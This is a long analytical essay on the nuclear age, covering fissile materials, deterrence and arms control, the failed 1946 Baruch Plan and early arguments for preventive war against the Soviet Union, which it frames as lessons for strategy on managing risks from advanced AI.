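# The nuclear age as a danger managed without an end, and what it implies for AI strategy

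## The choice between ending a danger and managing it

The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August 1945. Many of the scientists involved expected other countries to learn how to make such bombs within a few years, after which both sides in a major war might have them. Governments could try to end that danger, or they could live with it and try to keep it small. To end it, they could remove the means of making bombs from every nation's control or use force against rivals before they had any. Ending the danger had serious advocates in the 1940s, but governments have lived with it ever since.

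An endpoint here is a state in which a danger is over and nobody has to keep working to contain it. A managed risk is a danger that continuing effort keeps low, with no date or condition at which the effort can stop. For a town below an old dam, the flood risk is managed for as long as engineers inspect and repair the wall, while draining the reservoir would be an endpoint.

The case for managing the nuclear danger rests heavily on the fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. "Without nuclear war" here means only that. States have exploded some 2,056 nuclear devices in tests since 1945, several governments have threatened to use nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states have fought conventional wars. These don't count as nuclear war, though some of them bear on how close the world has come to one.

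### Fission bombs, hydrogen bombs and the material they need

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium-235, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction stops. Above a certain quantity, called the critical mass, the reaction sustains itself. *Global Fissile Material Report 2022*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts from seventeen countries, states that the number of neutrons can double 80 times in a millionth of a second. It also states that only about one kilogram of material split in each of the bombs dropped on Japan, with the force of roughly 18,000 tonnes of chemical explosive, or 18 kilotons.

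A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses a fission bomb as its trigger. X-rays from the fission stage compress and ignite a second stage, where light nuclei fuse and release much more energy. The bombs of 1945 weighed about 300 kilograms per kiloton of yield. A modern thermonuclear warhead weighs about one kilogram per kiloton, so a warhead of 200 to 300 kilograms yields hundreds of kilotons and is light enough for one missile to carry several. Many older American and Soviet warheads exceeded a thousand kilotons, more than fifty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

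Both kinds of weapon need fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in a form fit for a bomb. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their weights, which differ by about one percent. Plants now do this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent uranium-235, and weapon designers generally want 90 percent or more. Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant must then extract it from the used fuel.

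IPFM calls the difficulty of producing these materials the main technical barrier to getting nuclear weapons. Designing a crude bomb is a much smaller barrier. The Hiroshima weapon fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, a design simple enough that states have built and stockpiled it without testing it. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore focus on monitoring the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. These are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

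There is a lot of fissile material to watch. At the beginning of 2025, the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). The IAEA assumes that a first Nagasaki-type bomb requires 8 kilograms of plutonium, including production losses. At that rate, the plutonium alone would be enough for about 70,000 bombs, although roughly three quarters of it is civilian or covered by a pledge not to use it in weapons.

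Taking a warhead apart does not destroy its plutonium core. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, reports that nearly 20,000 plutonium cores are stored at a single plant in Texas, in addition to the intact American warheads. Any plan to end the danger by dismantling the weapons would therefore leave behind the ingredient that is hardest to make.

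### Deterrence, arms control and abolition

Newcomers often run these three together, and they are quite different undertakings.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. If a surprise strike could destroy all of a country's weapons on the ground, its enemy would have a reason to strike early, and the country itself would have a reason to fire before losing them. States therefore try to build a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. The standard solution is to put them on submarines, which are hard to find. Kristensen and Korda point out that these submarines can also be destabilizing, because a modern missile fired from close to a coast arrives much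 sooner than one fired from another continent.

In arms control, states agree to limit weapons or their use but still keep weapons. The 2010 New START treaty, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each (roughly, those on long-range missiles and bombers). Such a treaty leaves deterrence in place. It aims to make the standoff cheaper or more stable, and it gives each side some knowledge of the other's arsenal.

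Abolition, or complete disarmament, is the elimination of all nuclear weapons. In the NPT, the nuclear powers committed to negotiate towards disarmament. In 2017, a United Nations conference adopted a treaty banning the weapons, with the support of 122 countries but none of the states that have them. South Africa is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it. The arsenal was small, and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons.

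Deterrence and arms control manage the nuclear danger, which takes more work than people may realise. That work has to continue for as long as the policy lasts, and the policy has no end date. Part of the work is replacing ageing weapons. Kristensen and Korda describe an American programme to replace nearly every part of the arsenal. Its new land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost, so the missile it was meant to replace in the mid-2030s will have to serve until at least 2050. British missile submarines reportedly went to sea for 60 to 70 days at a time in the 1970s. Refit delays have stretched that to between 150 and 200 days, which may have contributed to accidents and operating errors.

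### From one nuclear-armed state to nine

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a two-stage one in 1955. Britain, France and China acquired nuclear weapons between 1952 and 1964. The American arsenal peaked in 1966 at more than 32,000 warheads, and the Soviet arsenal in 1986 at about 45,000. The world total also peaked in 1986, at about 70,300, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which North Korea left in 2003. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate their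 arsenals in January 2026 as follows.

| State | First test | Warheads in usable stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 90 | 90 |
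| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| World | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world has about a sixth as many warheads as it had in 1986. States made that reduction without ending the nuclear danger, and it is now close to ending. The total still falls only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 during 2025, and between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads sit on missiles at high alert. Dismantling is slowing while new deployments speed up, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total will probably start to rise in the coming years.

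The treaties are in worse shape than the totals. New START expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. For the first time since 1972, there was no limit on the number of strategic weapons the United States and Russia may deploy, as Knox (2026) had warned the month before in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*. Karim Haggag, the director of SIPRI, writes in the summary of its yearbook (SIPRI, 2026) that the framework of strategic arms control "has collapsed". Kristensen and colleagues judge that all nine nuclear-armed states intend to keep their weapons indefinitely.

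### Annual and cumulative risk

Arguments about whether this is tolerable depend on two probabilities that are easily confused. Annual risk is the probability that the catastrophe begins in a given year. Cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once over a stated number of years. An annual risk can sound negligible even when the corresponding cumulative risk does not.

The link between them is short. Suppose that in any year the world reaches without catastrophe, the chance that the catastrophe begins in that year is p. The chance of getting through the year is then 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the cumulative risk is whatever remains:

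cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With an annual risk of 1 percent, a round number used only for illustration, the chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. The cumulative risk is therefore about 39.5 percent. Adding 1 percent fifty times would give 50 percent, which is too high because it counts futures with repeated catastrophes more than once. If the annual risk changes over time, the chance of getting through is the product of each year's chance of avoiding catastrophe.

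Good management lowers p, so each further year adds less to the cumulative risk but still adds something. Ending the danger reduces p to zero, so the cumulative risk stops growing. If the danger in the example ended after 20 years, the cumulative risk would stay at about 18 percent.

Nobody can observe p directly, so people infer it from history, models or judgment, and their estimates differ widely. Anyone giving an estimate also has to specify which catastrophe it covers. The use of one weapon in a regional war is a different event from a full exchange between Russia and the United States, and its probability must be higher if every full exchange starts with a first use.

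### Four positions and where they part

People who plan for advanced AI are interested in nuclear history because they face a similar choice. Some plans would limit the risk from superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks) for as long as the effort can last, while others aim to end the danger. Nuclear weapons are one of the few dangers on that scale that governments have a long record of managing.

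Four positions have shaped the nuclear argument. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership, under which a world authority, and no national government, would control the dangerous stages of atomic energy from the mine onwards. A second position was preventive war, which is begun to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, not to pre-empt an attack thought imminent. During the American monopoly some people argued for such a war, or for threatening one, because they thought a war with the Soviet Union would be far worse once both sides had the bomb. Governments chose a third course, deterrence with arms control. Its defenders can point to eight decades without nuclear war and to the lack of a proven better alternative. Abolitionists, who hold the fourth position, reply that a policy that must succeed every year will eventually fail.

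Much of the disagreement over abolishing nuclear weapons is about what would happen afterward. People would still know how to build the bomb, and much of the fissile material would remain, so a disarmed state might rearm quickly during a crisis. If inspectors had to guard against that forever, abolition would still leave a risk to manage, perhaps a much smaller one, and would not strictly be an endpoint. Defenders of deterrence stress this problem. Abolitionists argue that 81 years without nuclear war don't prove deterrence is safe. That record is what we would expect if the annual risk were tiny, but it could also occur with a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

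A related dispute is over how to interpret the accidents, false alarms and crises of those years. People who think safeguards and cautious leaders kept them from ending in nuclear use will put the annual risk low, while those who think chance decided several of them will put it a good deal higher and doubt that the next eighty years will go the same way. People also disagree about how long management can last, since it depends on governments that change, weapons and warning systems that wear out, and treaties that can lapse with no successor, as New START did.

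## Ending the danger by agreement: the Baruch Plan

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, wanted governments to agree on control before anyone had a bomb. He made this case to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August, arguing that the United States should tell the Soviet Union about its project and open talks on international control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt, in which he warned of an arms race after the war and asked for a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security. He gave no detail on inspection, raw materials or the order of steps. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but it had mostly led the president to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

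Scientists inside the American project were reaching similar conclusions. The Jeffries Report of 1944, quoted in an Inkstick essay, called for "efficient international supervision" of nuclear energy. It was written by a group that included Enrico Fermi and James Franck. Franck then chaired a committee in Chicago that produced the Franck Report in June 1945. The Franck Report predicted that the American lead would last only a few years. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any control agreement needed, and proposed showing the bomb to other nations on uninhabited ground first. It added that a paper agreement would not be enough without real controls.

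In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee to work out such controls, chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. The committee appointed a five-member board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After more than seven weeks of nearly full-time work, the board produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

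### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants started with the idea most people had, a treaty banning atomic weapons with inspectors to enforce it. They abandoned it unanimously.

Countries do mostly the same things to produce nuclear power as to make bombs. They mine uranium, then enrich it or run reactors that turn some of it into plutonium. If a treaty allows all this for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to judge what a government intends, and its neighbours know those intentions can change. Barnard and colleagues thought that fear of a neighbour's secret programme would be reason enough for a country to start its own, so a ban enforced by inspectors would encourage cheating.

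They also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. One estimate put 300 inspectors in a single plant of the kind that then enriched uranium, checking people as well as instruments and accounts. The work would consist largely of looking for bad faith in someone else's country, and they called the motive it offered "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did nothing but inspect would also fall behind the science. Nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. (The IAEA's inspectors now work under something close to the arrangement the consultants rejected, checking plants that states own and run.)

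### What the Authority would own and run

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations altogether. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into fissile material. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could make radioactive tracers, operate small research reactors and eventually run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority. That fuel would have to come from the Authority's own plants, which would generate power as a by-product, so they expected about half of all nuclear power to remain an international monopoly.

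Ownership by the Authority would change what an inspector had to find out. Under a simple ban, whether a uranium mine is legal depends on what the ore is for. Under the Authority, a mine, enrichment plant or large reactor run by anyone else would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. A government trying to arm in secret would need the whole chain from mine to bomb, and Barnard and colleagues thought an effort that big would be impossible to hide. Much of the inspecting would happen during other work, such as visits by the Authority's engineers to give technical advice at licensed power stations. The engineers would know the technology better than the station's staff.

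The scheme depended on uranium being indispensable, and it still is. The consultants did not expect fusion on earth in the foreseeable future. They were soon proved wrong, but hydrogen bombs need a fission trigger, so controlling uranium would have covered them as well.

Denaturing was a less reliable safeguard. It meant mixing the leased fuel with another isotope so that it would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process with enough effort, and they thought a diverted power reactor might yield a few weapons after two or three years. Doubts arose almost at once. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, records that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had already called scientists together to examine how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and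 Dafoe judge that relying on it was a mistake that people could plausibly have foreseen. Without denaturing, power stations that the consultants meant to leave in national hands would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run those too or accept a shorter warning.

### Seizure as a warning

Nobody expected the Authority to defend its plants with more than a token United Nations guard, so the consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized those on its territory, others could take over the ones on theirs. A seizure would be public, its only plausible purpose would be to make bombs, and it would happen before the government had any. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, later estimated the time from seizure to bombs at about 12 months, or much less if the government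 had prepared in secret.

The plan would have abolished ready arsenals, and with them the surprise atomic attack. An arms race would still have been possible, though everyone would have started it at roughly the same time. The plan was not quite an endpoint, because the Authority would have had to keep surveying deposits and redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work for as long as people knew how to make bombs. Barnard and colleagues were fairly frank about this, and hoped for arrangements that would stay valid for "the next decade or two". Under their plan, the danger would have been much easier to manage, because a government breaking the rules would have had to reveal the violation months before it had a weapon.

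### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. On 14 June 1946 Baruch addressed the new twelve-country United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he kept the Authority and most of its functions but added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The UN Charter lets each of five great powers veto Security Council decisions to punish anyone, and Baruch wanted that veto removed for atomic energy. The consultants had said very little about punishment and nothing about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the penalties could have included atomic attack, though in the speech Baruch left the nations to decide them.

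Baruch was also firmer about when the United States would give anything up. It would stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after a control system was working and punishments were in place. Acheson's committee had left that date open, though it made clear that the plan did not require the United States to stop production when the Authority opened. Zaidi and Dafoe count an early survey of Soviet uranium among the changes that favoured the United States, but much of that was already in the original plan. Barnard and colleagues had called control of raw materials, beginning with a geological survey, "the first job that the Authority must undertake".

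Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention to prohibit the production and use of atomic weapons (Gromyko, 1946). It reversed the Baruch Plan's order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. One committee would organize the exchange of scientific information, and another would work out how to ensure that states complied.

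Gromyko, like the consultants, thought inspection was not enough. At the end of July he told the Commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The consultants had concluded from the same premise that an international body must own the plants, but Gromyko concluded that control depended on cooperation among governments, with the Security Council imposing sanctions if necessary. Under his approach, the United States would have had no means of checking whether the Soviet Union kept its promise, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed sanctions against itself.

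The Soviet position shifted a little during the autumn. On 7 November, Foreign Minister Molotov cabled Stalin to suggest adding an international control body, created through the Security Council, to their disarmament proposal. The cable is in the Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. By December, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

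The Commission voted on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported ten votes in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. He called the veto over punishments the only major point of divergence. That seems too optimistic, since Gromyko was still asking that day for an early ban along the lines of his June draft. The vote also only sent a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. Debate went on into 1948, but the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International control*, part of a US Energy Department history.

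### Who would have to go first

The order in which each side would give things up was a more basic problem than the veto. In 1946 the United States had a few bombs and the plants to make more. The Soviet Union had no bombs, but it had secrets, above all how far its bomb project had got and where its uranium was. Any agreement would have required both sides to give something up, and they could not have done it all on one day.

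Baruch wanted control to come before disarmament. The Authority would first survey uranium everywhere, so the Soviet Union would have to show foreigners where its mines were and, before long, its laboratories. The Authority would then take over the dangerous plants, and the Soviet project would stop. The United States would give up its bombs only after that. If it changed its mind before then, it would still have its weapons and would also have a list of Soviet targets. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made this criticism, writing that the Soviet Union held only two cards and that the plan asked it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

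If the ban had come first, as Gromyko wanted, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union. If a secret Soviet project had continued, it might have produced the only bombs in the world. Even if it hadn't, the United States would have given up the weapon it was counting on to offset a much larger Soviet army in Europe. It would have kept the engineers and know-how to rebuild its bombs, but it would have had to do so in the middle of a crisis.

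A little algebra shows why changing the order doesn't help. Let G be what a government gains if both sides complete the plan, and L what it loses if it takes its step and the other side then stops. Let q be the chance, in its own estimate, that the other side will carry on. Compared with no agreement at all, the step is worth taking only if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means

q > L / (G + L)

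If the potential loss is four times the gain, the government has to be more than 80 percent confident that its rival will comply. In 1946 neither side was that confident in the other. Reversing the order of the steps reduces the potential loss for one side but increases it for the other.

The usual remedy is to move in small alternating steps, so that L is never large. The consultants proposed something similar, with information released and plants transferred in stages. This approach works badly when a step can't be undone. For example, a government can't take back the location of a uranium mine once it has revealed it. The Americans faced the same difficulty with scientific knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped rival up to a year out of five.

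Barnard and colleagues saw the imbalance from the American side, assuring readers that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This advantage made the plan easier to defend in Washington but gave Moscow a strong reason to refuse it. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* concentrated on this point, asking why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

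A neutral party might have reduced the risk by guaranteeing each step, but none existed. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organization would in reality probably be American, and the ten votes on 30 December are unlikely to have changed his mind.

### Why it failed

Historians give several explanations, and they are not equally good.

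The most obvious reason the Baruch Plan failed is that the Soviet Union was determined to have a bomb. Stalin committed himself fully to the project after August 1945, and the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite doubt that he would have agreed to any form of international control. He seems not to have feared an arms race, and he was set against foreign missions on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If so, Soviet determination was partly a response to the American position, and the two can't be treated as separate causes.

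American officials would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. According to OSTI, this was because they thought Soviet troops threatened Europe while American forces were going home. Many also believed that the monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage and would last for years, so they had little reason to give it up without getting much in return. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years, but Groves later likened Soviet industry to an oxcart beside an automobile. The first Soviet test came a little under five years after Bush and Conant's warning.

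Secrecy made all this worse. Before Hiroshima, it kept the question from nearly everyone who might have thought about it, and afterwards it kept officials from knowing what they were bargaining with. In January 1946 a military planning committee assumed that the Air Force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Truman had no clear idea of the number until 1947, when the figure visibly shocked him. If the United States had offered to stop production during the talks, it would have built only a handful fewer bombs, but hardly anyone in Washington could have known that.

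Domestic politics explains much of the proposal's form. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan, and he promoted his position on the veto so hard to the American public that he left himself little room to retreat. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's approval. Meanwhile, the scientists who cared most about international control spent much of 1946 fighting instead over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States.

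Neither secrecy nor politics seems to have been decisive in the plan's failure. Without Baruch and the dispute over the veto, the American proposal would still have been the Acheson–Lilienthal report. That report also allowed the Americans to go on making bombs while foreigners surveyed Soviet uranium, and it would have put mines and reactors inside the Soviet Union under international management. Better-informed officials might have offered more, but they would still have needed Stalin to open the country.

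The last explanation is that neither side was negotiating sincerely. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up what hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, while the Soviet side wanted propaganda and information about the American programme. Both proposals fit this explanation, since each asked the other side to take the larger risk first. But a government that wanted agreement and distrusted its rival would have made much the same opening bid, so we can't judge either side's sincerity from the proposals alone.

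### Whether any version could have been accepted

Some people now want a Baruch Plan for AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe wrote with AI in mind. One lesson they draw is that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy if the technology is frightening enough and politics is unsettled. The United States did formally offer to give up the most powerful weapon in the world. I would not put much weight on this, since an offer carries little risk when the people making it expect a refusal, and Zaidi and Dafoe themselves call the support for the plan tenuous and often cynical.

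Their other lessons are more discouraging. Technical experts can shape a proposal but need political sense, secrecy does harm, and policy tends to come from muddle more than strategy. They find that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. They think better policymaking would probably not have saved it, and that success would have taken very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength. They also warn that this is a single case with limited Soviet sources, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding that each cause was enough.

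The earliest alternative that seems worth testing is Bohr's, an approach to Moscow in 1944. It would have removed half of the sequencing problem, because the United States did not yet have an arsenal to hold on to. But the Soviet Union would still have had to let inspectors in, and Bohr had no proposal for that. Another alternative was the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme with the veto left in place. That would have removed the loudest quarrel while giving up almost nothing strategically, but it would not have changed the stages.

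The third, and I think the best, was for the United States to stop making bombs on the day the uranium survey began. This was plausible, since a State Department plan of December 1945 had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. A production freeze would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint, and the United States would have kept its existing bombs as insurance. Congress might well have refused, but if it had agreed, Stalin would have had to either admit foreign surveyors or explain why he would not.

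I think he would have refused. All three versions would have let foreigners run, or at least see, the most secret industry in the Soviet Union, and nothing yet published shows that he was willing to consider this. But no one offered him the third version. The record of 1946 shows that two lopsided proposals failed, and it is weaker evidence about whether a balanced one would have failed.

Soviet archives could help show whether the talks were certain to fail. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's personal files, but they come mostly from the last three months of 1946, when both positions had hardened. The Digital Archive's editors say that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. It would be more useful to have the June and July records of the discussion that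 produced Gromyko's draft, and any instructions from those months on what he could concede if the Americans changed their position. Permission to accept international management of Soviet mines as a fallback would be strong evidence that failure was not certain, while an order to keep talking and settle nothing would nearly prove that it was. The American equivalent would be a record of Truman or Baruch considering an early halt to bomb production, and of who talked them out of it.

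## Ending the danger by force: preventive war during the US monopoly

The Soviet Union would not accept the Baruch Plan, and until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Some people in Britain and the United States wanted to use that monopoly to make it permanent, either by threatening the Soviet Union with war or by starting one. Their argument had four premises:

1. The Soviet Union will build atomic bombs within a few years.
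2. Once both sides have them, war between them is likely sooner or later.
3. That war would be far worse than one fought while only the United States has the bomb.
4. War now, or a believable threat of it, would stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, describes the moral reasoning as utilitarian. By this reasoning, if the only alternatives are a small one-sided nuclear war now and an immense two-sided one later, the small war is the right choice because it does less harm.

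The comparison can be written down. Let A be the harm done by a preventive war and B the harm done by the later, two-sided war. Let p be the chance of the later war if the United States waits, and r the chance that it happens anyway after a preventive war. Waiting has an expected cost of pB, and fighting costs A + rB, so fighting does less harm only if

p − r > A / B

If the later war would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, the preventive war reduces expected harm only if it cuts the later war's probability by more than ten percentage points. Someone could therefore support preventive war without thinking the later war was certain, or even likely. But the argument fails if the supposedly small preventive war turns out to be large, or if it barely reduces the chance of a later war because the Soviet Union or somebody else builds the bomb anyway.

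Threatening war looks less harmful than starting one. If the rival gives in with probability s, war follows only if it refuses, and the expected harm from fighting falls from A to (1 − s)A. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed this version.

### What Russell proposed

Russell had opposed the First World War and supported the Second. He wanted a world government with armed forces strong enough to stop any country from going to war, and after 1945 he thought Stalin's government was the main obstacle. In October 1945 he proposed in *Cavalcade*, a British magazine, that the Western countries form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after having time to think, he wrote, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that an alliance should make Russia choose between joining on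 the alliance's terms and war. He was inclined to think Russia would agree to join.

Scholars still argue over whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for war outright from calling for war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control. He finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly urged a threat that he thought would probably succeed. Russell never called for an unconditional attack, and in a private letter of September 1945 he wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to set up a world empire. But in May 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, Russell still wanted the threat made even though he wrote to Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

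Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, goes further in Russell's defence, arguing that he never publicly advocated preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants the confession, while a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after the verdict wants the execution. Lackey takes the opposite view, arguing that because the ultimatum told the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty, the difference between a conditional and an unconditional call for war "virtually dissolves". Perkins objects that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its system of government.

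Blitz is probably right about what Russell hoped for, but Russell meant the threat he advocated. When the BBC asked him in 1959 whether he would have carried it out, he said he would, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". At least once, he also expected the threat to end in war.

The evidence for some of the words attributed to Russell is weaker. After he spoke at Westminster School in November 1948, the newspaper *Reynolds News* quoted him as saying that the West must either fight Russia before it had the bomb or lie down and be governed by it. Russell denied saying this, and Blitz could not find it in the typescript or the published text, although two biographers repeat it. In the published version, Russell lists three outcomes "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before Russia has the bomb, war afterwards, or submission.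 He dismisses submission and says the choice between the other two seems clear. He was answering a question about Britain's chances in another war, so he was ranking bad outcomes more than proposing a plan, though it is easy to see why some of the audience thought he was proposing one.

Threats also faced a practical objection. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed patiently containing Soviet expansion, warned in 1947 that threats could put the Kremlin's prestige at stake and leave it unable to yield even when yielding made sense. Blitz considers Russell's failure to answer Kennan a weakness. If Kennan was right, threatening war lowers s, the chance of compliance on which the proposal depends.

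### Von Neumann, Szilard and the officers

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, is credited with the most quoted line in this debate: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Writers often date it to 1950. Blitz traces it through two later books to an article by Clay Blair in *Life* from February 1957, the month von Neumann died. The line is therefore a journalist's report, published years after the remark. Other sources also count von Neumann among the advocates of preventive war, so the sentiment is probably his, but the exact wording is uncertain.

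Leo Szilard, the physicist whose approach to Roosevelt in 1939 led to the American bomb project, is a more doubtful case. The political scientist George Quester lists him as an advocate of preventive war in *Nuclear Monopoly*, according to a review by Blackwell, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has described him the same way. The evidence seems to be other people's recollections and a 1944 letter in which Szilard wanted all deposits of bomb material controlled, "if necessary by force", without saying what kind of force or against whom.

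Given the later evidence, Szilard should not be listed as an advocate of preventive war. In a memorandum of March 1945, printed alongside his *Letter to Stalin* (Szilard, 1947), he described preventive war as the greatest danger in an arms race. He also thought it unlikely that the United States and Britain could police the world and stop Russia by force from making bomb material, though he accepted armed intervention against smaller countries that tried to make it. When the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the letter, its editor wrote that Szilard refused to consider preventive war morally justifiable.

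Some senior officers made the case for preventive war in writing. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a memo of April 1948 in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, was the main author of a published survey of the air war against Japan. It argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy you, so destroying that force first is defence. Anderson taught similar ideas for years without attracting much notice.

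In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation ...". The administration disowned the speech. Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, so neither man was proposing the one-sided war that Russell had in mind.

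It is hard to say how far such views spread. Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist, later wrote that before 1950 preventive war was a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. Gentile thinks the idea had more support than that, and his best evidence comes from official papers. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could seriously damage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this, marked the relevant paragraphs for him, and noted that the decision was political.

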